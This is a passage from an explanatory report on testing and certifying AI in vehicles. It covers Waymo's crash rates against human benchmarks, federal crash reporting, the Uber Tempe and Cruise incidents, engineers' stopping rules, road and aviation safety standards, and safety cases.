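The formula also assumes that the rate stays constant, but a software update can change it. In the strictest reading, the count of miles restarts with every release. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, added about 50 million miles between March and June 2026, or nearly four million a week. At that pace, one software version would need well over a year to reach 275 million miles. Injury crashes provide evidence much sooner. At Waymo's benchmark rate for human drivers, a week's mileage would produce 14 or 15 injury crashes, so a week with eight or fewer would show that the new version still has a lower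 rate. But this evidence arrives only after the version is on the road, so engineers have to rely on the other kinds of test before then.

### Crash reports without mileage

Since 2021, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has required operators of automated vehicles to report crashes under a Standing General Order. The order doesn't require them to report mileage, and crash counts are misleading without it. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) counts 537 incidents with injury or property damage in 2024 and 1,021 in 2025. Waymo's annual driverless mileage roughly tripled over the same period, from 40 million to about 120 million, and NHTSA raised the reporting threshold in June 2025. The near doubling of incidents is therefore not evidence that the cars became more dangerous.

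Only Waymo publishes enough data for outsiders to calculate a crash rate, according to Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, who work for Waymo, in *Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems*. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), an independent study, had to limit its rates to Waymo for the same reason. It counted 53 incidents from 2021 to 2024 for Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, and 10 were serious enough that someone might have called the police, but calculating a rate from those 10 requires knowing how far the cars drove.

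Tesla publishes miles between crashes for cars whose drivers supervise the software. That figure measures the driver and the software together, so it isn't comparable with Waymo's. Tesla also accounts for most of the federal crash reports involving driver assistance, which *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) attributes more to the size of its fleet than to a higher risk per mile. Chinese operators such as Baidu announce the number of rides and total distance. The US order doesn't cover crashes in China, and China appears to have no public equivalent that would let outsiders match those distances to crashes.

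*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) compares the mix of crash types for driverless cars and human drivers, which doesn't require mileage data. The share of crashes in which one vehicle turns across another's path is 0.23 to 0.46 times as large for driverless cars as for human drivers, and the share of single-vehicle crashes is 0.19 to 0.56 times as large. The comparison covers every operator that files reports, but 79% of its driverless crashes are Waymo's. It also can't show whether driverless cars crash more or less often, since a fleet could have a smaller share of turning crashes because it has more crashes of other kinds.

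### Waymo compared with human drivers

*Do time of day and day of week matter*, by Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, appears to be the newest peer-reviewed comparison. Awan (2026), reposting a Waymo blog entry, says *Traffic Injury Prevention* accepted it. All its authors work for Waymo. They compared crashes over 127 million driverless miles, up to September 2025, with police-reported crashes in the same four counties in 2023. Human crash rates are highest between midnight and 4 a.m., and Waymo drives a larger share of its miles late at night and in inner cities than people do. So they used traffic counts to calculate how often people would crash if they drove at the same times and places.

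Waymo's website has newer figures that haven't been peer reviewed, though its methods come from earlier peer-reviewed papers. The company reports 271.3 million driverless miles through June 2026: 92.1 million in Phoenix, 82.4 million in the San Francisco Bay Area, 67.1 million in Los Angeles, 21.1 million in Austin and 8.6 million in Atlanta. It adjusts its benchmark for location but not for time of day.

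Teoh and colleagues work for or with the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded research body. Their preprint, submitted to a journal, covers 50 million miles from 2021 to 2024.

| Outcome | Peer-reviewed study | Waymo's site | IIHS preprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 82% lower (77–88%) | 82% lower (79–85%) | 81% lower (68–89%) |
| Airbag in any vehicle | 86% lower (80–93%) | 82% lower (77–85%) | – |
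| Serious injury or death | 90% lower (78–100%) | 95% lower (85–99%) | – |
| Crash worth reporting to police | – | – | 68% lower (60–75%) |

The ranges are 95% confidence intervals. Those in the middle column are approximate because they were calculated from the crash counts implied by Waymo's percentages, with the benchmark treated as exact. The implied counts are about 183 injury crashes, compared with 1,024 expected from the benchmark; 80 airbag crashes, compared with 437; and three serious crashes, compared with 58.

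### How well the comparison holds up

All three comparisons leave out freeways, so they provide no evidence about driving at freeway speeds. Waymo had begun offering freeway rides but paused them in May 2026 to fix its driving around construction sites, according to the newspaper report *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans*. The cities in the comparisons also get hardly any snow.

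Human drivers don't report every crash to the police, so Waymo raises its injury benchmark by assuming that 32% of injury crashes go unreported. Without this correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%. The airbag benchmark has no such correction, and the reduction in crashes that deploy an airbag is just as large.

IIHS researchers instead read the description of every crash and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. They judged 64 of the 372 driverless Waymo crashes reportable. This step is subjective, but only a large error would change the result. At the human rate, Waymo would have had about 203 reportable crashes, so the researchers would have to have wrongly excluded 139 of the other 308. Police were involved in some way in 16% of all the incidents they judged not reportable. Adding that share of Waymo's 308 would still leave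 its rate about 44% below the human one.

The choice of human drivers for comparison affects the size of the reduction more. For San Francisco, Waymo's benchmark is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while IIHS's human rate is 1.27. The correction for unreported crashes explains only a small part of the difference. Most of the rest probably comes from geography, since IIHS used the whole urban region, including Oakland, while Waymo gives the most weight to the dense streets where its cars drive most. Correcting IIHS's figure for unreported crashes and comparing it with Waymo's current rate of 0.67 gives a reduction of about 64%, not 90%. Waymo's benchmark better matches where the cars drive, but it also depends more on modelling.

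The peer-reviewed study's adjustment for time and place is easier to test. It raises the human rate by a factor of 1.41 to 1.71. Without the largest of these factors, Waymo's injury rate is still about 69% lower than the human rate.

Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) reports another objection, that a new car full of sensors should outperform a human fleet with old cars and distracted drivers, and that automatic emergency braking may explain much of the gap. Insurance data allow a comparison with newer cars alone. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a study of 25.3 million Waymo miles by the reinsurer Swiss Re and Waymo. Compared with recent human-driven cars, Waymo had 86% fewer property damage claims and 90% fewer bodily injury claims. Compared with all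 human-driven cars, the reductions were 88% and 92%, so vehicle age makes little difference. Both groups still include drunk and tired drivers, and Teoh and colleagues point out that outperforming them doesn't by itself make a car safe.

Many of Waymo's cars are also empty, which leaves fewer people to injure. In the IIHS sample, 31 of the 64 cars were empty. Jang estimates that empty cars account for about 42% of the difference between driverless and human-driven cars in the share of crashes that injure someone. Driverless cars also have fewer crashes, which this estimate does not cover. Waymo replies that its airbags go off whether or not anyone is inside.

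### Blame, and who writes the reports

None of the three rates depends on who was at fault. IIHS judged that Waymo's car was or may have been the main contributor in 10 of the 64 crashes. The pattern is clearest in rear-end crashes. Every two-car rear-end crash has one striking and one struck vehicle, so the ratio of striking to struck is 1 for human drivers as a whole. Jang estimates a ratio of 0.12 (95% confidence interval 0.05 to 0.23) for driverless cars in the more serious crashes, which means they strike another vehicle about once for every eight times they are struck.

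That ratio would also fall if driverless cars braked so abruptly that other cars ran into them. IIHS's rates give some evidence against this, because other cars rear-ended Waymo's vehicles 40% less often per mile than they did human-driven ones. With only 13 such crashes, though, the interval runs from 65% lower to 3% higher. In the data on Waymo's site, front-to-rear crashes make up 88 of the roughly 183 injury crashes, and their rate is only 48% lower than the benchmark, compared with 96% lower for crashes at intersections.

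Companies with an interest in the results supply most of the evidence. Waymo lets anyone download its mileage and crash lists, but outsiders can't check the mileage against an independent record, and IIHS also had to use Waymo's figures. Operators also write the crash descriptions. Jang ran these through a language model and compared its output with the recorded damage. The damage records showed that the automated car had struck the other vehicle in 26 crashes, but the model identified only seven of them. Jang therefore used the damage records for the rear-end ratio.

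A fleet may have driven enough miles to give convincing evidence about its rate of serious injuries but not its death rate. At the 2024 US average of 1.20 deaths per 100 million miles, 271.3 million miles would result in about 3.3 deaths. A fleet with exactly that death rate would have two or fewer deaths over that distance about 37% of the time, so a low count would be weak evidence that a fleet is safer than average. Waymo says it hasn't driven far enough to compare deaths separately. Even a fatal crash may provide little evidence about the software. For example, in September 2025, a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car and fell, and another car then hit and killed the rider.

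Phil Koopman, a safety researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, told reporters that aggregate safety dashboards can serve as public relations because they play down unusual cases, traffic jams and minor incidents. In IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), its president, David Harkey, calls the cars safer than human drivers "on a limited scale". He also thinks the federal data are too poor to monitor a large expansion. Reading every description by hand won't be practical for long.

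### Why disengagements are a weak measure

Before companies had driverless fleets, the press often compared them by disengagements, times when a test driver took over or the software handed back control. California's testing rules required companies to report these counts. A low count can result from good software, but it can also result from easy roads or a test driver who waits longer to take over.

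Disengagement counts depend partly on when a company tells its test drivers to take over. Suppose two companies test identical software for 10,000 miles each. One tells its drivers to take over at the first doubt and records 20 disengagements. The other tells them to wait until a crash looks likely and records two. The second company looks ten times better, even though its testing is riskier. Disengagement counts also can't be used to assess driverless service, which has no test driver to take over.

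A disengagement is more useful to the developer, who can replay the situation in simulation and check whether the car would have crashed if the driver had not taken over. This check measures danger, although its result depends on the simulator.

### Tempe, March 2018

A test driver who doesn't watch the road produces very few disengagements. On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a wide road. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that the driver had been looking at her phone and named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It also criticised Uber's risk assessment and its supervision of drivers.

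The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The car was then roughly 110 metres away, travelling at about 44 miles per hour, and full braking would have stopped it in about 25 metres. But the software kept changing its classification of her between a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. With each change it discarded her earlier positions, so it couldn't detect that she was moving into the car's path. It also wasn't designed to account for pedestrians away from a crosswalk. The software identified the danger 1.2 seconds before the impact, but then held back the braking for one second, a delay Uber had built in to avoid braking for false alarms.

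The unstable classification may have come from a neural network, but the NTSB did not show that a network caused the death. Engineers had chosen, in ordinary code, to discard the positions and delay the brakes. A metamorphic test could have exposed the first choice by changing an object's label halfway through a recording and checking that its estimated speed stayed about the same. A closed-loop simulation of a person walking a bicycle across the road, with no help from the driver, could have exposed both choices. The lidar monitor by Bansal and colleagues, described earlier, would have avoided the labelling problem because it only checks whether an obstacle is there.

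### San Francisco, October 2023

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car from Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car braked but hit her as well. It stopped, then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet (6 metres) underneath it.

Cruise recalled the software the following month. The company wrote in its recall notice that the collision detection system had mistaken the impact for a side impact. The car was designed to leave the traffic lane after a side impact, but in this case it should have stayed where it was. Cruise didn't specify in the notice whether a neural network made the mistake. A network may also have lost track of the woman once she was partly under the car, but no public finding established that a network was at fault.

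Many simulation-based searches for failures would have missed this one because they end a run at the first collision. To find it, testers have to continue the run after the collision, place a person against or beneath the car, and check that the car stays still. They also need to give the collision detector wrong readings to check that one wrong reading can't start a dangerous manoeuvre.

The case also shows a weakness in the federal records. Cruise's first reports to NHTSA left out the dragging, and in 2024 the company accepted a consent order for failing to report the crash fully. Anyone who relied on those reports would have recorded an impact caused by another driver and missed the dragging, for which Cruise's software was responsible.

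### School buses, 2025 and 2026

US drivers must stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. In October 2025, NHTSA opened an investigation after a Waymo car in Atlanta drove around such a bus. The school district in Austin then reported 19 illegal passes by Waymo cars since the start of the school year. In December, Waymo recalled the software in about 3,000 vehicles. The company had already updated the software, but the district said the cars kept passing its buses illegally afterwards.

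The driving software behaved incorrectly around stopped buses. The recall didn't establish whether a network had failed to recognise the lights and stop arm or whether the planner had made a wrong decision with correct information. Engineers could check the first possibility by testing the network offline on images of buses. They could check the second by giving the planner the correct signals in simulation and requiring the car to stay stopped until the lights go off, a requirement similar to the temporal-logic rules for ships in the section on simulation. They would have to repeat both tests after each update.

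None of the reported passes caused an injury, so the injury rates above do not include them, however many miles those rates cover. Finding them required looking for the violation itself. In Austin, cameras on the buses provided the evidence.

Investigators also have to judge crashes that are classed as minor in the statistics. In January 2026, a Waymo car near a school in Santa Monica, California, hit a nine-year-old who ran out from behind a double-parked SUV. The child had minor injuries, and the NTSB and NHTSA opened investigations. Waymo said the car had braked from 17 miles per hour to under 6 before the impact. As in the example of the parked van, the question involves more than detection and braking, and NHTSA also asked whether the car should have been driving more slowly outside a school at drop-off time.

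## What engineers report and what standards and regulators accept

Before each release, engineers have to decide whether their proofs, tests, simulations and road records are enough. *In the Driver's Seat* (Song, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with nine people who develop or test automated driving systems, each at a different company. The companies are in six countries, and six of the companies have more than 10,000 employees. The researchers recruited seven of the nine through their own contacts and didn't inspect any test records. The interviews therefore show which practices exist but not how common they are.

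### How nine companies decide that testing is enough

The interviewees first plan tests around the function and its requirements, since a parking function needs different scenarios from motorway driving. They then choose where to run the tests. Ordinary simulation is enough to check many driving decisions, but it can't reveal a slow processor or a faulty connection. To find those faults, engineers connect the real vehicle computer (hardware-in-the-loop testing) or a whole car to a simulated world. Track and road tests add real sensors and traffic. Eight of the nine interviewees described some version of this progression, and teams return to earlier stages when the software changes.

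One engineer said that a network may behave differently once it runs in the car. To fit the network into a small computer, engineers store its weights with fewer digits or remove some of the weights. This changes the function the network computes, so they run the simulations again. A proof about the original network wouldn't automatically cover the smaller one.

The companies use several rules to decide when to stop testing, and some people gave more than one answer. One engineer compares the results with requirements that the team set before testing began. Two rely partly on experience where the boundary is unclear, and two said that time and resources limit how much they test. Two others look for saturation, meaning that the cars keep behaving as expected as the mileage grows. Saturation is weak evidence about rare faults, since a fleet has about a 90% chance of driving a million miles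 without seeing a fault that appears once every 10 million miles on average.

None of the nine had a general solution for deciding what counts as "safe enough" or for failures that occur once and then can't be reproduced.

### One car maker's verdict on the research

Song and colleagues worked with practitioners at one company for their rapid review of end-to-end driving. Two of the paper's four authors work at Volvo Cars, but the paper doesn't name the company it studied. Four practitioners proposed 12 questions, and five rated them from 1 to 5. The two questions that the review addresses, on how an end-to-end design changes testing and on completeness, tied for first place with an average of 4.40. The credibility of simulators came next, at 4.20.

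With only five raters, the difference between 4.40 and 4.20 is equivalent to one person changing their rating by one point. The gap was larger between two versions of the same question, with arguing completeness scoring 3.40 for driving systems in general and 4.40 for end-to-end systems.

A group of 21 practitioners, eight of whom had helped to write or rate the questions, then discussed the 17 selected papers, all but one of them about critical scenarios. Some of the verdicts were:

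| Method | Practitioners' response |
|---|---|
| Calculate the hardest situations that a car can still handle, then test those | Highly valuable, because differences between systems show most clearly near the limit |
| Estimate failure rates with subset simulation | Already used in similar forms, but difficult with many parameters |
| Put a misleading pattern on a simulated pedestrian's T-shirt | Highly relevant, because clothing colours had caused missed pedestrians in practice |
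| Change pixels throughout a video to mislead steering and acceleration | Unclear whether a real camera would ever record such images |
| Use reinforcement learning to break any of several requirements | Hard to interpret, and possibly unrealistic |
| Generate dangerous driving videos from several camera views | Promising, but difficult to fit into existing tools |

The doubt about pixel changes applies to many local robustness proofs too, though a proof for a small box of images also covers ordinary sensor noise that stays within the box. None of the 17 papers proves a property of a network.

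The company couldn't adopt some methods even if they worked, because many of its scenarios are recordings of real drives, which engineers can't freely modify. The practitioners also wanted a common framework for comparing the methods, since each paper reports results in its own setting.

The one paper on completeness describes a method that starts from driving skills such as changing lanes. The method finds recordings of each skill, learns which speeds and distances occur together, and generates plausible variations. The practitioners found the method relevant but still didn't know how much coverage to aim for.

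### What the larger surveys add

The survey by Liao and colleagues reached more people, but 59% of its 100 participants work at research institutes. The team sent 5,200 emails, mostly to addresses found on GitHub, and received 206 responses. They kept 90 of these and added ten from a pilot. About 53% of the industry practitioners focus on real-world testing, while 62% of the academic researchers use simulation platforms. Methods that search for failures were also more common in research institutes.

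Twenty participants work on end-to-end systems, five of them at companies. None of the 20 reported white-box testing, which requires full access to the network's internals. Most proofs in this field require the same access, so the answers suggest that such proofs are rare in end-to-end work. However, five participants at companies are too few to represent the industry.

*On the Practices of Autonomous Systems Development* (Goseva-Popstojanova, Hood and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey that developers in several industries answered between April and June 2019. Of 129 respondents, 110 continued past the first question. The authors are repeating the survey. Until the new results are available, this one serves mainly as a baseline from before the newer standards.

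### Why full coverage doesn't settle when to stop

Scenario coverage measures how much of the operational design domain the tests have reached. Engineers list attributes such as weather, light, road type and pedestrian clothing, divide each into a few values, and count the combinations they have tested.

Ten attributes with four values each give $4^{10} = 1{,}048{,}576$ combinations. Few teams can test all of them, so others may settle for testing every pair of values, such as rain with darkness. There are $45 \times 16 = 720$ pairs, and about 30 well-chosen tests can cover them all. Those tests would cover 100% of pairs but only about 0.003% of full combinations.

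Suppose the detector misses people only when the sun is low, the road is wet and the clothing is pale. Any three attributes have 64 combinations of values, and 30 tests can include at most 30 of them, so a test set with full pair coverage can easily leave out this combination. Even a test that includes it may pass, because it uses one pedestrian at one distance. If nobody listed clothing as an attribute, no coverage figure will show that it is missing.

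Recorded traffic gives some information about what the list leaves out. Suppose engineers sort 100,000 independent encounters into types and find 50 types that occurred exactly once. A standard statistical estimate, the Good–Turing estimate, puts the probability that the next encounter is of a new type at

$$\frac{\text{types seen once}}{\text{encounters}} = \frac{50}{100{,}000} = 0.05\%$$

A fleet with a million encounters a day would then have about 500 encounters of new types daily. Most may be harmless. The estimate also depends on how engineers define a type, so merging "child on scooter" with "child on foot" can lower it without making the car safer.

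A stopping rule can combine coverage with limits on the failure rate and on new types of failure. Setting these limits before testing prevents a team from stopping as soon as the results look good, but someone still has to choose them.

### Standards for road vehicles

ISO 26262, whose second edition dates from 2018, covers hazards that arise when electrical or electronic parts malfunction. A broken camera cable is a typical example. Engineers rate each hazard by how severe the harm could be, how often the situation occurs and how easily people could avoid the harm. The ratings determine how rigorous the development process must be.

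ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers hazards that can arise without a malfunction, such as low sun that hides a pedestrian from a working camera. The braking delay built into the Uber car in Tempe is another example. Patel and colleagues explain that the standard sorts scenarios by whether engineers know about them and whether they are hazardous. Engineers reduce the known hazards by changing the design or limiting where the car may drive. They must find the unknown hazards before they can reduce them, for example with the simulation searches described earlier.

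ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, supplements both standards for AI in road vehicles. It is a publicly available specification (PAS), which needs less agreement than a full ISO standard. Under it, engineers derive safety requirements for the network and its training and test data from those for the vehicle. They then verify the trained network, monitor it in use and assemble the evidence into a safety argument. The document sets no error rate that every pedestrian detector must meet.

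UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products such as driverless cars, was first published in 2020 and reached its third edition in 2023. It requires a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The standard lists topics the argument has to address and requires an independent assessment, but it does not prescribe a number of test miles. After release, the company must also track measurements that could show a claim to be false. If it claims that the car misses at most one pedestrian in a million, it needs a way to count misses on the road.

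### The United Nations rules of 2026

These standards are voluntary unless a law or contract requires them. On 24 June 2026, a UN forum adopted two texts that UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) describes as the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving. Countries that approve each type of vehicle before sale can use UN Regulation 185, which covers cars, buses, lorries and some lighter vehicles, according to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules. Countries that let manufacturers certify their own vehicles, such as the United States, can use a global technical regulation.

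GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for a new UN Global Technical Regulation* (2026) summarises the main duties in the second text. A manufacturer must have a safety management system, test the vehicle in simulation, on tracks and on roads, and present a safety case. It must also monitor its vehicles after release and report on their performance. Simulation tools must meet credibility criteria. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal to amend WP.29/2026/139* (2026), dated two weeks before the vote, would require manufacturers to document the scope and limits of each set of simulation tools.

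According to electrive's *UNECE adopts regulatory framework for fully autonomous vehicles* (2026), the system must drive at least as safely as an attentive and competent human. The fleet crash comparisons instead use the average driver as their benchmark.

According to notes from a March session, posted on GlobalAutoRegs, the drafts rely more on the management system, safety case and monitoring than on strict test methods with pass/fail criteria. This leaves room for new kinds of evidence, but two authorities could judge the same evidence differently. A guidance document is meant to reduce such differences. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026) lists it as still a draft, due for discussion in September 2026.

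Electrive points out that the new regulation doesn't by itself allow driverless cars on public roads, because each country still decides whether to allow them. China's representative said her country's rules would build on the global text and add more detailed provisions.

### Aircraft

Aviation regulators have a strict process for ordinary software, DO-178C, in which developers trace each requirement to the code that implements it. *Approach Towards Semi-Automated Certification for Low Criticality ML-Enabled Airborne Applications* (Sridhar, Gupta et al., 2025) explains that this process doesn't fully cover a trained network, whose behaviour also depends on its training data.

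The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) developed the idea of learning assurance, which adds checks on the data, the training and the trained model. Aviation Week's *EASA Teams On First Guidelines For Machine Learning In Aircraft* traces the term to EASA's joint study with the Swiss company Daedalean. EASA's guidance also distinguishes levels of autonomy, from systems that assist a person to systems that act without one. EASA has published the final report of a later two-year project to find concrete ways for manufacturers to comply.

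In 2023 EASA and Collins Aerospace, an avionics manufacturer, published a study of formal methods as evidence for learning assurance. They used a network that estimates the remaining life of a mechanical bearing. Its inputs are measurements with a physical meaning, so engineers could write useful properties to check. Some properties limited how much a small change in the measurements could alter the estimate, and others required the estimate to fall as signs of wear increased. The study supports using proofs for networks of this sort, but it doesn't solve the problem of specifying what a network should recognize in camera images.

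A joint committee of two standards bodies, SAE International and EUROCAE, has worked since 2019 and is still preparing an international standard under two names, ED-324 and ARP6983. EUROCAE opened a draft for comments in August 2025. Slides from that month by SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) give June 2026 as the target for publication, but EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), published in June 2026, still lists ED-324 as under development.

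Regulators also need to connect the safety of an aircraft to the error rate of a network. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) describes a system that warns pilots when a taxiing aircraft approaches a "no entry" sign. The safety analysis starts from the permitted rate of lost warnings and concludes that the detector may miss about one sign in 5,000 (0.0002). The detector has 12 images in which to find each sign.

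Suppose the system needs six detections to confirm a sign, so it misses one if at least seven images fail. With a miss probability $q$ per image and independent misses, the condition is

$$\sum_{j=7}^{12} \binom{12}{j} q^j (1-q)^{12-j} \le 0.0002$$

This allows $q$ to be about 12%. If glare instead spoils either all 12 images or none, $q$ can be at most 0.02%, which is 600 times stricter. Engineers therefore need evidence about how misses cluster, as well as the miss rate on single images. Pai says that the guidance then available did not explain how to get from a safety target to requirements for the network.

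Sridhar and colleagues propose scoring less critical systems from 0 to 100, using a weighted sum of scores for four processes, including development and verification. With equal weights, a system that scores 40 on verification and 100 on the other three processes gets 85, which falls into their "strong assurance" band. Different weights can reduce this problem, but a system with a serious gap in one process can still get a high total.

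### A safety case for a pedestrian detector

A safety case can keep such gaps visible by linking each claim to its own evidence. Consider a car that drives at up to 14 metres per second (about 50 kilometres per hour) on dry city streets in daylight. The main claim might be:

*The detector reports a pedestrian in the car's path before the car is within 25 metres of her, in all but one in a million encounters where she is visible from farther away.*

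The argument first explains why 25 metres is enough. With the same brakes as in the parked-van example, the car stops in 12.25 metres, which leaves about 0.9 seconds for the system to react. It then has to show that the detector meets the limit. Suppose the engineers have this evidence:

| Evidence | What it supports | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Proof of local robustness around 1,000 images | No pixel change within the stated limit removes a detection in these images | Says nothing about other people, poses or light, and may not cover rounding in the car's computer |
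| 300,000 independent recorded encounters without a miss | With 95% confidence, at most one miss in 100,000 similar encounters | Ten times too weak for the claim |
| Three million random simulated encounters without a miss | At most about one miss in a million simulated encounters | Real images and pedestrians may differ from simulated ones |
| Two million encounters on the road without a known miss | At most about 1.5 misses in a million, if the records are complete | Misses without consequences may go unnoticed, and the software may have changed since |

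No row establishes the claim. The simulation reaches the right number, but only for simulated pedestrians. The road records come close, but the engineers would have to check them against another sensor to find unnoticed misses. They can't simply add the encounters together, since each row measures something different.

The engineers could collect more data or change the system. Suppose they add a lidar monitor that misses one obstacle in 1,000. If its misses are independent of the detector's, the detector may also miss one in 1,000 and the two together still meet the limit of one in a million. About 3,000 independent test encounters without a miss would support that lower requirement for the detector. But if heavy spray from a lorry blinds both sensors in one encounter in 100,000, the combined miss rate is at least ten times the limit, however well each sensor performs separately. The safety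 case then needs either evidence that on dry streets such spray occurs in fewer than one encounter in 100,000, or a rule that slows the car when it occurs.

### Whether a safety case invites confirmation bias

Nancy Leveson, a safety researcher at MIT, argued in 2011 that asking engineers to show that a system is safe encourages them to look for supporting evidence and overlook the rest. In the pedestrian example, a team close to its release date might dismiss a simulated miss as unrealistic but accept three million simulated successes without the same scrutiny.

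The standard example of a flawed safety case is that of the British Nimrod aircraft that caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006. All 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the people who prepared the safety case had widely assumed the aircraft was safe anyway, and had missed the dangers they were supposed to find.

Haddon-Cave still recommended keeping safety cases, but he wanted them to be shorter and concentrate on the risks, and he suggested calling them "risk cases". Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, who study assurance methods, propose that engineers record specific reasons why each claim might be false and then investigate them. The independent assessment in UL 4600 has a similar purpose. Leveson proposes starting from hazards and asking how the system could become unsafe, so she and the supporters of safety cases disagree more about what document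 engineers should produce than about the work itself.

There is little experimental evidence on whether any of these changes helps reviewers find more faults. A company can at least have a separate team with its own simulation budget try to disprove the claim, and include the failures that team finds in the safety case. Replacing the argument with a fixed list of tests would avoid some of the bias, but manufacturers could then tune their networks to pass those tests.
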